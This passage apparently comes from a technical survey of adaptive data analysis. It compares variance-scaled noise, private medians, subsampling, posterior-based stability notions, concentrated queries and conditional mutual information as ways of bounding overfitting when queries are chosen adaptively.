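The smaller noise is acceptable because the definition averages over records. Deleting record i moves the sample mean by (q(x_i) − μ)/(n − 1), and the average square of this shift over all records is σ²/(n − 1)². The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. With a noise variance of σ²/t, the average divergence is therefore t/(2(n − 1)²), whatever the value of σ². If a yes/no query is true of only 0.1% of records, deleting a "yes" record gives a divergence about 1,000 times the average, and a worst-case definition would have to use that larger figure for every answer.

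Deleting a record also changes σ², and hence the amount of noise, which reveals some information. If a query is true of exactly one record, deleting that record reduces the sample variance to zero. Without the minimum variance 1/T, the answer would then have no noise, and the divergence would be infinite. With the minimum, each answer is ALKL stable with parameter t/n², so k answers together have parameter kt/n².

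The accuracy theorem measures each error relative to the population standard deviation of its query, sd(q). Let τ² = √(2k·ln(2k))/n, which equals kt/n². If n and k are at least 20, then

E[max_j |v_j − q_j(D)| / max(τ·sd(q_j), τ²)] ≤ 4,

where v_j is the answer to query q_j and the maximum is over all k queries.

Overfitting accounts for half of the 4. Like the proof of the earlier mutual information bound, this proof uses the variational formula for KL divergence, but it first divides the error by max(sd(q), τ). Each record's contribution then has variance at most 1 and size at most 1/τ, so a variance-based bound can replace Hoeffding's lemma. For any λ up to nτ, the expected scaled error is at most τ²n/λ + λ/n, which equals 2τ when λ = nτ.

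The noise accounts for the other half. The largest of k standard Gaussian draws is typically at most √(2·ln(2k)), and the choice of t limits the noise's contribution to 2τ. The noise depends on the sample variance, which could be a poor estimate of the population variance for a query that the analyst chose after seeing earlier answers. The same information bound limits this effect, so that on average the sample variance is at most three times the larger of the population variance and τ².

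In an example with a million records and 10,000 queries, τ is 0.021. A yes/no query that is true of 0.1% of the population has a standard deviation of 0.032, so its error scale τ·sd(q) is about 0.0007. The added noise has a standard deviation of only 0.00015, and the 10,000 answers together contain at most 445 nats of information about the data. If the noise were scaled to the query's range instead, the error scale would be about 0.02.

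With the constants included, the bound on the expected largest error is 0.0027 if all the queries are of this kind. The KL stability bound for noise of a fixed size gives 0.030 at best, about 11 times as much. Splitting the data would leave each query 100 records, which would usually contain no "yes". But 0.0027 is still larger than the 0.001 that the analyst wants to estimate, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful answer at this sample size. The guarantee stops improving for properties with a frequency below about 0.045%, where the error scale stays at τ², or 0.00045.

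### A bound on the average, and the earlier median method

The theorem covers the worst of the k answers, but only on average over runs. For a guarantee that holds in 90% of runs, Markov's inequality raises the factor of 4 to 40 and the bound in the example from 0.0027 to 0.027. For 99.9% of runs, the factor becomes 4,000 and the bound exceeds 1.

The minimum noise level makes the algorithm differentially private, but with ε of order √(ln(1/δ)), too large for useful high-probability bounds. Feldman and Steinke left open whether a different analysis could prove a useful high-probability bound for their algorithm. Later work that measures stability from the answers already given obtained variance-dependent guarantees even for plain Gaussian noise.

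An earlier and more complicated method already had error that scales with the standard deviation, and with high probability. Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median*, split the data into chunks of t records, where t now denotes the chunk size. The algorithm computes the query's average on each chunk and returns a differentially private approximate median of these averages. Changing one record affects only one chunk and so moves the median by at most about one rank, however large the change in that chunk's average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the middle half of the distribution of chunk averages lies within two standard deviations of the population mean. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is therefore within

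2·sd(q)/√t + ζ

of the truth, provided that n is at least of order t·√(k·ln(1/β))·ln(k/(βζ)). The term ζ is a rounding precision that the analyst can make very small at little cost.

In the example with a million records, setting the unstated constant to 1 and ζ to 0.0001 gives an error of about 0.004 with 95% confidence. Lowering the allowed failure probability to one in a million raises the error only to about 0.007. The median method is therefore safer for someone who needs reliability, while variance-scaled noise is simpler and has a better average guarantee. The median method also works for any estimator the analyst can compute on a chunk, even one with infinite variance, because the result depends on the middle of the distribution, not its tails.

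### Random subsamples instead of added noise

Both methods add noise on purpose, but Blanc (2024), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, showed that the randomness of subsampling can be enough without added noise. The conference version appeared in 2023, and the later version has stronger bounds and simpler proofs. In Blanc's model, each query draws w records at random without replacement from the dataset and returns one of r possible outputs computed from them. The analyst sees only the output and may use it to choose the next query.

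Differential privacy gives a weak bound for a query that picks one of n records at random and reports whether it has some property. The query never returns "yes" if no record has the property, but returns "yes" with probability 1/n if one record does. So δ must be at least 1/n, and the standard theorems then allow only about n queries. KL stability gives no bound, because the divergence between these two output distributions is infinite in one direction.

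ALKL stability comes close to the right answer. Suppose that exactly one of the n records has the property. Deleting that record leaves n − 1 records without the property, and so does deleting any record from a dataset where none has it. The stand-in receives the same input in both cases, so it must print "yes" with the same small probability p. For the dataset with no "yes" records, the KL divergence is about p. For the dataset with one, the deletion removes the "yes" record with probability 1/n, and the divergence is then about (1/n)·ln(1/(np)). No choice of p makes both divergences small enough, and Blanc proves that the ALKL parameter must exceed ln(n)/(2n²) when n is at least 1,000. The 2023 version lost a factor of log n because it used ALKL stability.

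The later version deletes many records at once. An algorithm is leave-many-out KL stable with parameters m and ε if, for every dataset, the average KL divergence between its output and the output of a stand-in that reads a random n − m of the records is at most ε. Deleting more records makes a larger ε acceptable, because the information revealed by an answer is counted as (n/m)·ε. When half the records are missing, the stand-in can print "yes" with a probability of order 1/n. The information counted for a single "yes" record is then also of order 1/n, with no logarithm.

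The general proof for queries that read one record uses a simple stand-in. Let ℓ = n − m be the number of records it reads, and let c_y be the number of these that would produce output y. It prints y with probability (c_y + 1)/(ℓ + r), which means that it adds one to every count. If p_y is the probability of y on the full dataset, the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1 bounds the average divergence by

Σ p_y·(E[p_y(ℓ + r)/(c_y + 1)] − 1).

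If the draws were with replacement, c_y would be binomial, and the expectation of 1/(c_y + 1) would be at most 1/(p_y(ℓ + 1)). A classical comparison by Hoeffding shows that drawing without replacement can't make this expectation larger, so the total is at most (r − 1)/(ℓ + 1). Blanc extends Hoeffding's comparison to functions of several records, which gives a bound about w times as large for queries that read w records.

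### Composition and sample size for subsampling

To bound the total information revealed by many answers, Blanc tracks the average entropy of a random half of the records given the other half. With m = n/2, an answer with stability parameter ε lowers this quantity by at most ε on average, whatever the distribution of the dataset. The total entropy of the records is at least twice this quantity, with equality when the records are independent. So if the records were independent at the start, the total information revealed is at most twice the sum of the stability parameters. In the example where the records are all 0 or all 1, knowing half of them determines the rest, so the tracked quantity is zero before any query and can't fall when an answer reveals which case holds.

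This argument plays the same part as MI stability in Feldman and Steinke's proof, with half the dataset in place of a single record. For k adaptive queries, the result is

I(S; Y₁, …, Y_k) ≤ 4kw(r − 1)/n.

The analyst may also vary w and r from query to query, in which case the expected sum of w(r − 1) over the queries replaces kw(r − 1). A sample size n of order w·√(kr), plus a smaller term for ordinary sampling error, is enough to keep each query's output distribution on the sample close to its output distribution on the population. Using fresh records for every query would require wk records.

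With a million records, the bound for a query that reads one record and returns one bit is 0.000004 nats. Ignoring constants, the analyst can ask about n² such queries, or 10^12, instead of the n that differential privacy allows. Blanc suggests that methods such as stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model on small random batches, generalise without added safeguards because they already subsample. But the bound grows linearly with the number of possible outputs, so the theorem helps only when there are few of them. For a 32-bit number computed from one of a million records, the bound is about 17,000 nats, although 32 bits can carry at most 22.

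A statistical query q fits this framework if the mechanism turns it into votes. The mechanism draws a random record x, votes 1 with probability q(x) and 0 otherwise, repeats this many times and returns the average vote. Each vote is a separate query with w = 1 and r = 2. The average's variance is proportional to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the query's sample mean, so the noise is smaller for queries that are nearly always 0 or 1.

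With about ln(k/β)/τ² votes per query, every answer is within max(τ·√(q(D)(1 − q(D))), τ²) of the truth with probability at least 1 − β. The quantity √(q(D)(1 − q(D))) is the standard deviation for a yes/no query, but it can exceed the standard deviation for other queries. For example, a query that equals 0.5 on every record has a standard deviation of zero, but its votes are still fair coin flips.

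| Method | Records needed, up to constants, for error of order τ·sd(q) | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Private median of chunk averages | √(k·ln(1/β))·ln(k/(βζ))/τ² | with probability 1 − β |
| Noise scaled to the sample variance | √(k·ln k)/τ² | on average |
| Average of votes from random records | √(k·ln(k/β)·ln(1/β))/τ² | with probability 1 − β |

The median method has an extra error of ζ, and the other two have a minimum error of order τ². In the earlier example, with constants set to 1, the voting mechanism's error is about 0.0008 at 95% confidence and 0.0018 at a failure probability of one in a million. At 95% confidence, it reads about 20,000 of the million records per query. An analyst can also draw votes one at a time and stop early, for instance once a claimed value is clearly wrong. The guarantee holds if the total number of votes stays within the planned limit.

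### Where the high probability comes from

The bound on mutual information alone can't rule out rare, large failures. Blanc gets the stronger guarantee from a property of queries that read one record. If the dataset is divided into equal groups, drawing a random record from the whole dataset is the same as picking a random group and drawing a record from it. The analyst is therefore in effect querying many smaller datasets, each receiving a small share of the queries.

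The information bound shows that the probability of any one group being unrepresentative for the analyst's final query is at most a small constant. These failures need not be independent, because the analyst can use answers from one group to choose questions for another. Blanc adapts a theorem of Ronen Shaltiel from complexity theory to show that many groups are no more likely to fail together than if they were independent. If the whole dataset misrepresents the query, a noticeable fraction of the groups probably do too, and the chance of so many groups failing falls exponentially with the number of groups. The mechanism stays the same, whereas the earlier amplification method needed a censor and fresh subsamples.

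This proof fails when a query reads two or more records, because they may come from different groups. Blanc conjectures that the high-probability bound still holds. Until that is proved, the analyst can divide the data into n/w blocks of w records and treat each block as a single record. Blanc also gives a mechanism for approximate medians that keeps the groups separate and finds the answer by binary search, taking one vote from each group at every step. It resembles the private median method and needs a similar number of records, but it isn't differentially private with parameters strong enough to prove that sample size.

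Subsampling needs no added noise but still uses random bits, about 20 to choose one record out of a million. Cohen and colleagues prove that an analyst with unlimited computing power can defeat any mechanism that uses b random bits after roughly n + b queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Answering about n² queries from such an analyst therefore takes about n² random bits, and that many are enough for mechanisms like Blanc's.

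## Stability judged from the answers already given, 2019–2025

The notions so far compare an algorithm's outputs on different datasets. Another approach is to consider how the answers already given change the probabilities of possible datasets, and whether the analyst exploits that change in the next query.

Let v be the transcript, meaning all queries and answers so far. Before seeing v, an observer who knows D expects a randomly chosen record of the dataset to follow D. After seeing v, the observer expects it to follow another distribution, D_v. For a statistical query q, q(D_v) is the posterior mean of q's sample average given v. The gap q(D_v) − q(D) is the expected amount by which q overfits, given v.

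Suppose the dataset is 100 fair coin flips, and a mechanism reports the fraction of heads plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The fraction also varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the answer is 0.60, then on average half of the excess over 0.5 is noise, so the posterior mean of the fraction is 0.55. The answer's error of 0.10 is the sum of the 0.05 between the answer and the posterior mean and the 0.05 between the posterior mean and the true value of 0.5.

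### Redrawing the dataset after the answers

*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) bounds these two parts separately. The bound on the first part uses a new dataset, drawn after the last answer from the distribution of datasets given the transcript. The new dataset and the transcript have the same joint distribution as the original dataset and the transcript. So if all answers are within α of their averages on the original dataset with probability 1 − β, they are also within α of their averages on the new dataset with probability 1 − β.

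By then, however, the answers are fixed. Suppose one of them is more than α + c from its query's posterior mean. Then its expected distance from the query's average on the new dataset is also more than α + c. That distance can exceed α by at most 1, so, given such a transcript, sample accuracy fails with probability greater than c. Since sample accuracy fails with total probability at most β, these transcripts have probability at most β/c, whether or not the mechanism is private.

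Differential privacy bounds the second part. By Bayes' rule, D_v(x)/D(x) equals the probability of v given that a particular record is x, divided by the overall probability of v. Under pure differential privacy, changing one record changes the probability of v by a factor of at most e^ε, so the ratio is at most e^ε. The posterior mean of any query is then within e^ε − 1 of the truth, for every transcript. When δ > 0, the gap exceeds e^ε − 1 + 2d with probability at most δ/d. Together, the two parts give

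Pr[some error > α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d] ≤ β/c + δ/d.

This proof gives the same √k/α² rate as the earlier monitor argument, but with much better constants. With Gaussian noise, dividing β and δ by small numbers loosens the accuracy and privacy bounds only slightly, because they depend only on the square roots of the logarithms of 1/β and 1/δ.

Suppose an analyst wants 10,000 answers within α = 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. By the formula of Jung and colleagues, this takes about 930,000 records with Gaussian noise, compared with about 6.4 million if the analyst splits the data. Splitting needs fewer records below about 300 queries. The privacy parameter ε can be about 0.046 here, whereas the monitor proof of Bassily and colleagues requires α/64, or 0.0016. Jung and colleagues found that even with numerical optimisation, the monitor bound beats splitting only on far larger datasets.

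The proof uses Bayesian reasoning, but the guarantee holds for every D. By contrast, *Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis Guarantees from Subgaussianity* (Elder, 2016) assumes that D is drawn from a known prior. For a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for discrete data, a mechanism that answers with posterior means can handle a number of adaptive queries exponential in n. This matches the bound for queries fixed in advance, but it depends on the prior being correct.

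### Local statistical stability

Ligett and Shenfeld (2020), in *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization*, base a stability notion on the distance between D and D_v. They define the stability loss of an output y as the TV distance between D and D_y. In the coin example, the answer 0.60 has a loss of 0.05. An algorithm is locally statistically stable for D, with parameters ε and δ, if

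E[max(loss(Y) − ε, 0)] ≤ δ.

It follows that the loss exceeds 2ε with probability at most δ/ε. Post-processing preserves the property.

An algorithm that publishes the first of n records has a loss of at most 1/n, because a randomly chosen record is the published one with probability 1/n. For algorithms that may use any rule to choose which record to publish, Ligett and Shenfeld's bound shows that an ε of about 0.06 is enough with a million records and δ = 10^(−6). By contrast, an algorithm that publishes its whole dataset with probability 0.01 has a loss of nearly 1 whenever it publishes, if D is continuous.

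This notion suffices for generalisation when the answers are also accurate on the sample. A statistical query takes values in [0,1], so its posterior mean differs from its true mean by at most the loss. The resampling argument bounds the rest of the error. Ligett and Shenfeld's proof uses a monitor and requires smaller parameters. To keep errors below 0.1 with 95% probability, it requires ε = 0.025 and δ of about 4 × 10^(−7). With the same ε, the resampling argument allows δ of about 0.0006, if the answers are accurate enough on the sample.

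The notion is also necessary for keeping answers close to both the sample average and the population mean. After seeing v, an analyst who knows D and the mechanism can ask a query that equals 1 on every record value that v has made more likely, and 0 elsewhere. The posterior mean of this query exceeds its population mean by exactly the loss. If the loss is large, usually no answer can be close to both the sample average and the population mean. Ligett and Shenfeld prove that if k answers are not stable with parameters 2α and β, the mechanism can't answer k + 1 queries to within α/5 of both values with a failure probability of at most 2αβ/5 for each.

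The equivalence therefore holds up to constants and one extra query. It assumes sample accuracy because a mechanism with D built in could reveal the whole dataset and still answer every query correctly. It also concerns the worst possible next query, so an analyst who would never ask that query may be safe even when the loss is large.

### Composition and its cost

Stability composes by the triangle inequality, since the distance from D to the distribution after two answers is at most the distance after the first plus the further distance caused by the second. Ligett and Shenfeld prove that both parameters add up over k algorithms, provided each algorithm is stable under every distribution over datasets that earlier answers could induce.

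The earlier example of the hash and the publisher shows why the theorem needs this condition. Any single record is still uniform given the hash, so the hash has zero loss. The publisher is stable for a fixed string, with δ of about 10^(−6), but it is not stable under the distribution that the hash induces, so the theorem does not apply to this pair.

The condition solves the conditioning problem but is hard to check, because the distributions depend on the unknown D, all the earlier algorithms and the analyst's strategy, and records drawn from them are usually dependent. Differential privacy is a property of the mechanism alone. When the records are independent, it implies local statistical stability with parameters e^ε − 1 + ε and δ/ε, for ε up to 1/3 and δ up to ε. This implication can fail after earlier answers have made the records dependent, so an analyst would have to add up the privacy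 parameters first and convert the total at the end, which gains nothing over using differential privacy directly.

Adding losses also gives up the √k saving from noise. Suppose each of 20,000 records has 10,000 independent features, each a fair coin flip, and the analyst asks for the frequency of every feature. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, each answer has an average loss of about 0.0002. These losses add up to 2, which is useless as a bound because a TV distance is never more than 1. The actual loss of the whole transcript is about 0.02, because the answers shift D in unrelated directions.

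Ligett and Shenfeld also prove a bound in which one part grows only with √k, but the average losses still add up in full. In *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity* (2021), Shenfeld and Ligett acknowledge that the notion lacks natural composition guarantees and has led to no new insights about algorithms.

### The harm of adaptivity as a covariance

Local statistical stability measures what the answers reveal, whether or not the next query uses it. Shenfeld and Ligett bring the next query into the calculation. For a record value x, let

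K(x, v) = D_v(x)/D(x).

This is the Bayes factor, which measures how much the transcript has raised or lowered the probability of x. If X is a fresh draw from D, then

q(D_v) = Σ D_v(x)·q(x) = Σ D(x)·K(x, v)·q(x) = E[K(X, v)·q(X)].

The probabilities D_v(x) sum to 1, so K(X, v) has mean 1, and q(D) equals E[K(X, v)]·E[q(X)]. Subtracting this gives

q(D_v) − q(D) = Cov(q(X), K(X, v)).

On average, a query therefore overfits only to the extent that it correlates with what past answers revealed. Large values of K do not cause overfitting if the next query is unrelated to them. Pure differential privacy keeps K between e^(−ε) and e^ε for every record value, which is a stronger condition than generalisation requires.

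The identity also gives two upper bounds on the gap. For queries with a given range, the largest possible gap is the range times the TV distance between D and D_v. For queries with a given standard deviation, it is that standard deviation times the standard deviation of K.

In the example with 10,000 features, K has a standard deviation of about 0.05. A new query that is true of half the population can therefore overfit by at most 0.025 on average, and one that is true of 0.1% of the population by at most 0.0016. The yes/no query that overfits most is in effect a weighted majority vote over the features, with more weight on features whose answers were further from one half. Its expected overfitting is 0.02, the same as the loss.

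### Plain noise and unbounded queries

To use the identity, Shenfeld and Ligett needed a stability notion that depends on the queries and also composes. Their 2021 draft compares outputs on two datasets that differ only in having record x or record x′. The allowed privacy parameter for the pair is

γ₁·|q(x) − q(x′)| + γ₂·(q(x) − q(x′))²,

so the comparison is strict only for records on which the query has similar values.

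The final version of *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, published in 2023, replaces this notion with pairwise concentration, which builds on zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant of differential privacy suited to Gaussian noise. Both definitions compare an output's probability on a dataset s with its probability on another dataset s′, using the logarithm of the ratio between the two, where the output comes from running the algorithm on s. Zero-concentrated differential privacy limits the spread of this logarithm to that of a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, with the same ρ for all neighbouring datasets. Pairwise concentration replaces ρ with a function φ of the two datasets and the query.

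For one answer with Gaussian noise of standard deviation η, the function is

φ = (q(s) − q(s′))²/(2η²).

The values of φ add up over the queries the analyst actually asks. Those queries depend on earlier answers, so the total is random, and the composition theorem has to allow for this.

A rough calculation shows how the variance of the queries affects the number of records needed. Suppose each of k queries has a standard deviation of at most σ. Two random records then give answers that differ by about σ, so replacing one with the other changes each sample average by about σ/n. Over k noisy answers, this gives K a standard deviation of about σ√k/(nη). Multiplying by the standard deviation of the next query bounds the overfitting at about σ²√k/(nη). With noise of order α, keeping the overfitting below α takes about σ²√k/α² records.

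For queries with values in [0,1], the theorem guarantees that all k answers are within α of the truth with probability 1 − β if n is at least of order

max(1/α, σ²/α²)·√k·ln(kσ/(αβ)).

The usual differential privacy analysis has 1 in place of σ², so it requires √k/α² records, up to logarithms. Suppose an analyst asks 10,000 yes/no queries, each true of about 0.1% of the population, and wants errors below 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound requires 100,000 records and the differential privacy bound requires 100 million, for the same kind of mechanism.

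The new analysis also covers unbounded queries, such as the average of a normally distributed measurement. Differential privacy gives no guarantee for such queries when the noise is fixed, because a single record could move the average arbitrarily far. Shenfeld and Ligett require only that the query be sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with variance σ². The number of records needed is then of order σ²√k/α², times the same logarithm.

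The resampling proof of Jung and colleagues must be changed here because it assumes that no error exceeds 1. Shenfeld and Ligett instead use the whole tail of the noise distribution. Their bound implies that, for 10,000 answers, every answer is within about 7.4 noise standard deviations of its posterior mean with 95% probability.

This guarantee holds with high probability, whereas the one for Feldman and Steinke's variance-scaled noise holds only on average. But the amount of noise here is the same for every query, so the analyst must know a bound on the variance in advance, and the error is no smaller for queries with unusually low variance.

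### Concentrated queries on dependent records

The variance-based guarantee assumes independent records. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) studies the case where records may depend on one another. It uses a model that Raef Bassily and Yoav Freund introduced in 2016, in which the analyst may choose any distribution over datasets but may ask only concentrated queries. A query is concentrated with parameters h and γ if its average on a fresh dataset differs from its true mean by at least h with probability at most γ.

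Some such restriction is unavoidable. Suppose every record in a dataset equals 1/2. The dataset may come from a distribution that produces all 1/2s or all 0s with equal probability, or from one that produces all 1/2s or all 1s with equal probability. The true mean is 1/4 in the first case and 3/4 in the second, and there is no way to tell from the data which case holds. The sample average is a good answer to concentrated queries fixed in advance, as long as there are far fewer than 1/γ of them.

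Adaptive queries are much harder. Rapoport and colleagues prove that an analyst can defeat any mechanism that adds independent noise from a fixed distribution to the sample average. The number of queries this takes is of order

min(1/γ, ln(1/(hγ))/h²).

With h = 0.01, γ = 10^(−6) and 72,500 records, the construction divides the possible record values into 100 groups of a million values each. A single random index between one and a million selects one value from every group. The dataset contains 725 copies of each selected value, so anyone who learns the index knows the whole dataset.

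The analyst assigns random 0s and 1s to the values in the first group, and 0 to all others. The sample average is then either 0 or 0.01, so the query is concentrated under any assignment. After each answer, the analyst updates a score for every index, based on whether high answers tend to coincide with a 1 for that index. On average, the correct index gains h/6 per query and the others gain nothing. After enough queries the correct index has the highest score, and the analyst asks whether a record belongs to the dataset with that index. This query has a sample average of 1 and a true mean of one in a million, but it is still concentrated because the two are this far apart for only one dataset in a million.

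Rapoport and colleagues also prove a nearly matching upper bound. For constant accuracy and failure probability, adding Laplace noise to the sample average is enough for a number of queries of order

min(1/γ, 1/(h²·ln²(1/h))).

The proof compares the real mechanism with an imaginary one that adds the same noise to the true means. The imaginary mechanism's answers reveal nothing about the dataset, so the sample averages of the analyst's queries stay close to their true means with high probability. As long as every sample average is within h of its true mean, each real answer has nearly the same distribution as the imaginary one. A composition argument from differential privacy then shows that the differences grow only with √k.

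For independent records, Hoeffding's inequality shows that every statistical query is concentrated, with γ = 2e^(−2nh²). If queries on dependent data have the same level of concentration, noise addition can support at most about n adaptive queries, compared with about n² for independent data. The example's parameters match Hoeffding's inequality, so the limit is on the order of 72,500 queries instead of about 5 billion.

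The difference comes from how much an analyst must learn to reconstruct the dataset. In the example, the analyst needs only one index out of a million, or about 14 nats of information, while a dataset of 72,500 independent coin flips contains about 50,000 nats. Low variance can reduce the noise and the number of records needed when records are independent, but concentration can't replace independence for mechanisms that add noise to the sample average. The lower bound doesn't cover other mechanisms, and whether one of them could answer more than about n concentrated queries is still open.

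## Conditional mutual information and the limits of information bounds, 2018–2026

Publishing one of 10,000 records hardly affects generalisation. But if the records are real numbers from a continuous distribution, the published number reveals infinitely many digits of the data. The mutual information between dataset and output is then infinite, and so is the error bound based on it.

This defect rules out mutual information for one of the simplest problems in learning theory. A threshold function is 0 below a cut-off and 1 from there upwards. Suppose a learner receives n records, each a number labelled by an unknown threshold function, and must output a threshold function that agrees with every label. Any such learner predicts new labels well from a moderate number of records. But Bassily, Moran and colleagues proved that if there are N possible numbers, every such learner reveals information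 of order at least (ln ln N)/n² under some distribution. *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2018) removed the division by n², so the lower bound no longer weakens as n grows. The improvement uses the fact that shuffling the records before learning never increases the mutual information. The bound grows very slowly with N, and for 64-bit numbers ln ln N is only about 3.8. On the real line, however, N is infinite, and no finite bound covers every distribution.

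### Coin flips in place of records

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid the problem by measuring something that is always finite. Draw 2n records from D and arrange them in a table of n pairs. For each pair, flip a fair coin to decide which of the two records goes into the dataset. The n records left out, called ghost records, exist only in the analysis. Conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that the output Y gives about the coin flips C to someone who already knows the table Z:

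CMI = I(Y; C | Z).

For example, with n = 3 the table might be:

| Pair | Record if the coin shows 0 | Record if the coin shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 47 |
| 2 | 31 | 5 |
| 3 | 88 | 60 |

If the coins show 0, 1 and 1, the dataset is 12, 5 and 60. An algorithm that prints the first record reveals only the first coin, which is one bit, or 0.69 nats. The smallest record is 5 with probability 1/2, and 12 or 31 with probability 1/4 each, so printing it reveals 1.5 bits. Printing the sum of the records reveals all three coins, because the eight possible sums are all different.

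CMI averages such figures over tables drawn from D and never exceeds n bits, but it can still be too pessimistic. With continuous data the possible sums nearly always differ, so an exact average has the maximum CMI for every n. Yet the average of many Gaussian records hardly changes what an analyst should believe about any one record, so it allows very little overfitting.

The error bound follows from the same kind of proof as the one for mutual information. The ghost records are fresh draws from D, so the expected generalisation error equals the expected gap between a query's average on the dataset and its average on the ghost records. If the query were independent of the coins, this gap would average zero, because reversing a coin reverses the sign of that pair's contribution. Each contribution lies between −1/n and 1/n. That range is twice as wide as in the earlier proof, and the bound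 is twice as large:

|E[q(S)] − E[q(D)]| ≤ √(2·CMI/n).

The conditional mutual information (CMI) bound is 0.012 for the algorithm that publishes one of 10,000 records. For the algorithm that publishes all 10,000 with probability 0.01, CMI is about 69 nats and the bound is 0.12. The earlier bounds for this second algorithm were 0.26 from mutual information, for records with a million possible values, and 0.01 from TV stability.

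CMI is an average, so like mutual information it controls rare failures poorly. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

Pr[error ≥ α] ≤ (3·CMI + ln 3)/(nα²).

A bound based on conditional mutual information (CMI) requires a number of records that grows in proportion to 1/β, where β is the failure probability. No bound based on CMI alone can do much better, since an algorithm with a CMI of b bits can publish its whole dataset of n records with probability b/n.

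### A threshold learner that reveals less than two bits

For thresholds, CMI succeeds where mutual information fails. Steinke and Zakynthinou analyse a learner that places the cut-off at the smallest record with label 1. Given the table, the smallest such record is in the dataset with probability 1/2. If it isn't, the next smallest is the cut-off, again with probability 1/2 unless the two belong to the same pair, in which case it must be in the dataset. The search continues in this way, so the output has an entropy of at most

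1/2·1 + 1/4·2 + 1/8·3 + … = 2 bits,

or 1.39 nats, whatever the table and however many records there are. The mutual information is infinite for continuous data.

When a learner makes no errors on its sample, a sharper bound limits its expected population error to CMI/(n·ln 2). For the threshold learner this is 2/n, or 0.0002 with 10,000 records. The true value is at most 1/(n + 1), so the bound is within about a factor of two. The tail bound is far looser, limiting the probability of an error above 0.05 to 21% when the true probability is below 10^(−200).

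The result extends to any class of yes/no classifiers with a finite VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. For each such class, some learner minimises errors on the sample and has a CMI of at most d·ln n + 2 nats. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that not every learner meets this bound. For example, a threshold learner could encode the whole dataset in the low-order digits of its cut-off. It would predict just as well, but its CMI would be close to the maximum. This high value is appropriate because an analyst could use those digits to overfit badly.

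### CMI bounds from stability

All the stability notions in the earlier sections limit CMI. Once the table is fixed, the records in the dataset are independent, each with two possible values, so the argument that turned KL, ALKL and MI stability into bounds on mutual information applies unchanged. For TV stability, Steinke and Zakynthinou fix all the coins but one. The output's information about the remaining coin is then at most the TV distance between the output distributions for its two values.

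| Condition | CMI is at most | Error bound from CMI | Error bound without CMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL stability, κ | κn | √(2κ) | √(κ/2) |
| ALKL or MI stability, ε | εn | √(2ε) | √(ε/2) |
| Pure differential privacy, ε | ε²n/2 | ε | ε/2 |
| TV stability, τ | τn | √(2τ) | τ |
| (ε, δ)-differential privacy, ε ≤ 1 | (2ε + δ)n | √(4ε + 2δ) | e^ε − 1 + δ |

Going through CMI weakens the error bound in every row. With τ = 0.01, TV stability alone gives a bound of 0.01, while going through CMI gives 0.14. But CMI puts different kinds of guarantee on a common scale. Neither TV stability nor differential privacy with δ > 0 implies any bound on mutual information for continuous data, and VC dimension is not a stability notion, yet an analyst can use CMI to add up guarantees of all three kinds if they chose the algorithms in advance.

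### Universal CMI

If two algorithms run separately on the same data, the CMI of the pair is at most the sum of their CMIs. This bound can fail when the second algorithm depends on the first one's output. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe a counterexample in which the first algorithm outputs a noisy sketch of the dataset, and the second does something bad only if the sketch is correct.

In a numerical version, the records are 10,000 random 40-bit strings. The first algorithm prints the first bit of each record, flipped with probability 0.45. It satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 0.2, and its CMI is about 25 nats. The second algorithm takes any list of 10,000 bits and publishes the dataset if the list matches at least 52.5% of the records' first bits. A fixed list matches about 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the second algorithm publishes with probability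 about 3 in 10 million, and its CMI is about 0.002 nats. But the first algorithm's list matches about 55%, so the second algorithm almost always publishes when given that list. The CMI of the pair is about 6,931 nats, the maximum.

CMI fails to compose for the same reason as mutual information. In CMI, the coins are no longer fair and independent once the analyst has seen the noisy bits. Taking the worst table instead of averaging over tables does not restore composition, because that version of CMI also assumes fair coins.

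Universal CMI drops this assumption. It is the largest value of I(Y; C) over all tables and all distributions of the coins, including those in which the coins depend on one another. Like MI stability, universal CMI composes because the second algorithm's bound covers whatever distribution the coins have once the analyst has seen y₁. If the two algorithms have universal CMIs of at most b₁ and b₂, the chain rule gives at most b₁ + b₂ for the pair. In the example, the second algorithm's universal CMI is 6,931 nats, because the maximum includes tables in which every record's first bits match the list.

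The VC bound still holds for universal CMI. An analyst can therefore train ten classifiers in turn on the same million records without adding noise, and can choose each hypothesis class (of VC dimension 5) after seeing the earlier results. If each learner satisfies the VC bound, their total CMI is at most 711 nats, and the expected error of any query derived from the ten classifiers is at most 0.038.

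Differential privacy gives much weaker bounds on universal CMI than on ordinary CMI. A pure ε-private algorithm has a universal CMI of at most εn and an ordinary CMI of at most ε²n/2. With ε = 0.05 and 10,000 records, the resulting error bounds are 0.32 and 0.05 respectively. Steinke and Zakynthinou sketch why strong bounds on universal CMI are impossible in general, using the same idea as the decoder of Rogers and colleagues. If the coins always produce a codeword of an error-correcting code with nearly 2^n codewords, an algorithm that is differentially private with a small δ can reveal nearly n bits. As with mutual information, it is therefore better to add up the stability parameters first and then convert the total.

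### Convex optimisation as a test

In stochastic convex optimisation, a learner chooses a vector w of length at most 1 in d dimensions. Each record defines a loss that is convex in w and changes by at most a constant times the distance that w moves. The aim is a low average loss on the population. Stochastic gradient descent comes within ε of the lowest possible loss with about 1/ε² records, however large d is. Other algorithms that fit the sample equally well may need a number of records proportional to d. A bound that explains why gradient descent generalises therefore can't grow with d.

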